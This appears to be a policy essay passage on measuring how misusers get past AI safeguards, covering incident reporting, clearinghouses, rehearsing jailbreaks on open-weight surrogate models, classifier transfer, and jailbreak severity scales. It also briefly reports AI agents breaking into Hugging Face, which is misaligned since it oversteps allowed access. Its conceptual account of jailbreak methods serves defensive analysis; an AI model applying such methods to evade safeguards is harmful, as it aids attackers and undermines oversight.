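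Misuse outside forums and coding agents is also hard to see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, trains its members to jailbreak models for help with troubleshooting weapons, designing explosive devices and planning attacks. They don't say which techniques the group teaches. This training could happen entirely in person, and the group's use of a model might look like a few short chats from ordinary accounts.

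### Proposals for better data

New laws on incident reporting will probably add little to this evidence. California requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, says that state officials didn't think even the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, met the threshold. A case in which a criminal talks a model into debugging malware would fall much further short of it. The report adds that the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

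*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven choices in designing a reporting system, including which incidents count, whether harm must have occurred, whether reporting is compulsory and whether reporters can stay anonymous. A system meant to measure which methods people use to get past safeguards would need to include ordinary cases and failed attempts, which a system meant to warn governments of disasters would leave out.

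Standards bodies are working on common formats for recording AI incidents. One is the *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Global Framework* (2026) from ETSI, a European standards organisation. ETSI has considered building on the reporting framework of the OECD, an intergovernmental body, but the OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents* warns that this framework lacks information needed to handle cybersecurity issues, which involve a deliberate attacker. *Position* (2024) proposes a taxonomy for security incidents that would also describe a system's existing security measures. That description would be valuable for jailbreaks, because a pretext that gets past trained refusals may fail against a classifier.

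The Frontier Model Forum's new framework for rating jailbreaks is less useful for counting methods. Its scores for ease of deployment and ease of discovery would roughly separate a pasted template from an attack that needs a lot of computing, but they wouldn't identify the method, and a published string could score as high for discovery as a template. The framework also limits a jailbreak's overall rating by how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, so one that adds nothing gets a low rating, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains. Many of the pretexts in the recovered logs might add nothing, and a database of serious jailbreaks would then leave out the ones that misusers use most.

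Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks from researchers and users, grade them, notify every affected company and eventually publish how frequent and severe they were and how long each took to fix. A similar centre, CERT/CC, has coordinated the reporting and repair of software security flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that passes AI vulnerability reports to CERT/CC. A clearinghouse would make the companies' grading easier to check. But most of its reports would come from testers, so its statistics would share much of the contests' bias.

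Guru and colleagues call for a wider shared vocabulary for AI-enabled attacks, and Anthropic is discussing changes to ATT&CK with MITRE. Their proposed additions describe how attackers direct AI agents, not how they get past safeguards. Providers could classify those methods separately without publishing any prompts. They would take a random sample of banned accounts and record whether each user met a refusal, then whether they used a pretext, a template, decomposition, an automated tool, a computed attack or something the reviewers couldn't identify. An outside auditor could check some of the classifications. If a sample of 300 accounts showed no computed attacks, the upper limit on their share of banned accounts would be about 1%. Classifying that many accounts at half an hour each would take 150 hours.

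A sample of banned accounts would still leave out everyone the provider missed. Recovered logs could help estimate how many there are. If Talos gave a provider the logs of 100 attackers who had used its models, the provider could check how many it had already banned. If it had banned 30, that would suggest it catches about 30% of attackers like these. Comparing the attackers' methods would also show whether it catches some methods more often than others. Careful attackers are probably harder to catch than people who leave their logs online, so the rate for all attackers is probably lower. To include careful attackers, a provider would have to review conversations at random. If one in 10,000 involved misuse, it would need to screen three million to find 300.

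In September 2026, OpenAI said that decisions about AI development need evidence that people outside AI companies can "examine for themselves", according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. The company was announcing a process for disclosing its models' own misbehaviour. That process remains internal and voluntary, and it doesn't cover users who talk a model into misbehaving.

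## Does it matter in practice that attackers can rehearse on open-weight models?

One argument is that it matters very little. Misusers mostly get what they want from hosted models by using pretexts, rewording requests or splitting a task into smaller requests, and they don't need an open-weight model to practise any of these. When a hosted model does stop them, they can try another provider's model or download an uncensored one. Nearly all misusers would therefore carry on as before if they had no open-weight models to practise on.

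This is probably true of most criminals today. It is less certain for attackers who face the strongest safeguards, and it may stop being true as those safeguards spread.

### How far the cheap methods go

The recovered logs and threat reports show low-effort methods working on models without the strongest classifiers, but they aren't evidence that someone using a pretext would get much hacking help from Claude Fable 5.

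But someone whom Fable 5 refuses can switch to a model that is easier to jailbreak. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports 448 distinct universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 500 expert-guided combinations of techniques, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. For hacking alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok at $24. At the chip rent of $3 an hour assumed earlier, that would pay for about a third of one 22-hour run of the kind Hofer and colleagues used to compute a string for many tasks.

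Switching to another model doesn't help people who need something that only the best-guarded model can do, such as GTG-50020, who tried to reach an unreleased Claude model. There are probably few such people, but they are the ones for whom rehearsing on an open-weight model might be worth the effort.

Nobody can take back the open-weight models people have already downloaded, so the practical question is how much one more release helps attackers. An attacker who already has several open models that refuse harmful requests gains little from another, unless it is closely related to the hosted target, because attack strings seem to transfer best between models in the same family.

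### Why "rarely seen" doesn't mean "rarely useful"

The number of computed strings seen in real misuse is a poor guide to how well they work, because misusers who can get an answer by lying have no reason to compute one. Transfer tests are a better guide, and so far they also favour the sceptics, although Hofer and colleagues' tests on recent hosted models used strings from only one small model.

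Rehearsal needn't involve computed strings. A user could try a role-play or a false story on a local model and send the hosted one only the version that worked. That prompt would look like any other template or pretext, so the absence of computed strings from the logs is no evidence against this kind of rehearsal. The Talos study doesn't report any, although traces of it would be most likely to turn up on attackers' own machines.

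Attackers also learn very little from practicing by hand on a weakly guarded model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's results for prompt injection. Given up to 15 attempts, testers succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% of the time against Google's hosted Gemini 4 Argon.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 94% of attacks work on an open model, 2% work on a hosted one, and every attack that works on the hosted model also works on the open one. An attack that has worked on the open model then has a 2.1% chance (0.02/0.94) of working on the hosted model, barely more than the 2% chance of an untested attack. If only 10% of attacks worked on the open model, an attack that had worked there would have a 20% chance.

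A good practice target therefore has to be nearly as hard to break as the real one. This fits the earlier finding that strings transfer better from a model with more safety training to one with less than in the reverse direction. So developers who train open-weight models to refuse more reliably may also make them more useful for attackers to practise on.

### Why surrogates could matter more later

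Anthropic said in June 2026 that it wanted every jailbreak of Fable 5 to be either narrow or, if universal, very expensive to produce. It keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days to help it catch the rest. To the extent that this works, pretexts and templates will fail, and only people with money, skill and time will still get through.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the American standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof shows that a working jailbreak exists, but not how hard it is to find. It is therefore compatible with Anthropic's strategy, and also with the worry that a few capable attackers will put in the extra effort and then share what they find with everyone else.

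A made-up example shows how much sharing an attack could matter. Suppose classifiers stop 1,000 people trying to misuse a model, and five of them could get through, but only by computing an attack on a surrogate. Taking away the surrogates would stop those five, or 0.5% of the total. But suppose one of the five posts a string that works on any request, and ten more people start using it each day. If the string lasts 42 days, the average life of a small cluster of templates in 2023, 420 people will use it. If the provider blocks it after two days, 20 will.

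Much therefore depends on how quickly providers find and block a shared attack. Anthropic has promised to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock and to take immediate preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks. This helps less if people share the search program itself. State groups have good reason not to share, since they would lose a working attack if it became public, so hobbyists who want an audience are more likely to do so.

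Expensive future attacks may not need an open-weight surrogate, though. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, says hosted models had been hard to jailbreak because attackers couldn't see their parameters. It says this changed in February 2026 with Boundary Point Jailbreaking. The UK AI Security Institute developed this method, which needs only the target's responses. If CNAS is right, open-weight models had been a poor substitute for the hosted model's own parameters, and the best-equipped attackers can now attack without either.

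A surrogate would still let an attacker fail in private, which becomes more valuable as providers get better at monitoring.

The attacker's main difficulty is being unable to practise on the hosted model's classifiers. In June 2026 Willison wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with the attacks that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, and thought its classifiers were relevant to the answer. An attacker could rehearse on an open-weight classifier such as Llama Guard, but the transfer tests described above covered only models' refusals. Whether an attack that beats an open classifier also beats a provider's private one is probably the most important unknown here. If it does, surrogates would be much more useful against the best-guarded models.

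### Where people go when a safeguard stops them

If the worry about capable attackers is right, better classifiers should already have pushed some misusers towards more demanding attacks. FAR.AI instead expects a refused attacker to try several models until he gives up, attracts enough attention to get caught, or finds one he can break. It hasn't measured how often each happens, and none of the threat reports follows the same misusers before and after a provider added classifiers.

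The individual cases mostly fit FAR.AI's expectation. The chikungunya platform, the bird-flu researcher and the hacker who attacked Telegram apps all ended up on less restricted models. In the hacker's case, though, the first model's objections were the obstacle, and Talos does not report that a classifier was involved.

When a classifier blocks a Fable 5 user's request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, so the user doesn't have to switch models. Opus 4.8 can still refuse, but it is easier to get past.

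Classifiers have led paid testers to use more laborious methods, such as ciphers and automated queries, but these work directly on the hosted system. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warns that attackers are becoming more sophisticated, according to iAfrica. His example is long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions, which sounds closer to the forged instructions in Gray Swan's contests than to an unreadable string computed on an open-weight model.

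Misusers have used open-weight models in place of hosted ones, as the Telegram hacker and UNC6508 did. But no published case shows a misuser rehearsing on an open-weight model before attacking a hosted one.

Attackers can use an open-weight model as a replacement for a hosted model or to rehearse attacks on one. A replacement has to be good at the task, though attackers can remove its unwanted refusals. A small model that is useless as a replacement could still be useful for rehearsal if it refuses in much the same way as the hosted model.

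The Fable 5 episode provided some evidence on whether open-weight models can replace hosted ones. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, was among those that matched Fable 5's work in the Amazon report. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* concludes that people had already been able to use AI for malicious exploit-hunting for months. That is fair for simple flaws like the ones in the report, but the evidence doesn't show that Kimi could replace Fable 5, or the less restricted Mythos 5, on hard ones.

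### How the severity scales treat templates and computed attacks

After the episode, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks in hacking, which it calls Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It has four criteria:

- *Capability gain* measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
- *Breadth* is the number of different offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
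- *Ease of weaponisation* measures how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker has it.
- *Discoverability* measures how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically rated CJS-0. Otherwise Anthropic treats the calculated level as a minimum, which its staff can raise if, for example, the company has no quick fix. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and an attack technique found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

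The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on when it happens. An attacker who got a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would have gained a lot just before the flaw became public in December 2021. The same jailbreak would add nothing today, because security scanners detect the flaw.

The first version of the Frontier Model Forum's framework, from November 2026, has nearly the same criteria and scores each from 0 to 3. According to Ferreira, it uses capability gain and scope to rate a jailbreak's severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery to rate its likelihood. Capability gain sets a minimum and a maximum for the final rating. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework before then.

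The table gives illustrative scores for two invented jailbreaks on the Forum's four scales. One is a public template that makes a mid-level hosted model slightly more useful to a hacker than free tools. The other is a private string, computed on a surrogate model, that makes the best-guarded model behave as though it had no safeguards.

| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Scope | Ease of deployment | Ease of discovery | Total | Severity scores only |
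|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public template | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Private computed string | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| The same string after someone posts it | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 6 |

The template has the higher total, which is the right order for a provider worried about thousands of amateurs. A provider worried about one espionage group should rank the string higher. The group already has the string, so the difficulty of discovering it offers no protection against them, and the severity scores matter more. The Forum's ceiling helps here because the template's gain of 1 limits its final rating, whatever its total. Once somebody posts the string, it outranks the template on either measure.

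A new open-weight model can affect these scores in opposite directions. If it can do what the jailbroken mid-level model does, the template's capability gain falls to zero and the template drops to the bottom of both scales. If it is also a good surrogate, finding a string for a hosted model takes fewer queries and less money, which raises the score for ease of discovery.

Neither scale measures whether anyone is using a jailbreak. CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, has the same problem. Resilient Cyber reports that the US cyber-defence agency has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS, after years of complaints that it ignores whether attackers are exploiting a flaw. A separate system, EPSS, estimates the chance that someone will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. An equivalent for jailbreaks would need counts of real misuse for each jailbreak method, which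 providers don't publish. Those counts would also miss an espionage group's private string, which gets no severity score until somebody discovers it.

Resilient Cyber also objects that the companies whose models are being assessed control the scale, and would prefer an independent standards group to run it. In Barton-Cooper and Gleave's experience, developers listen when FAR.AI reports a weakness, but they dispute how severe it is and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.
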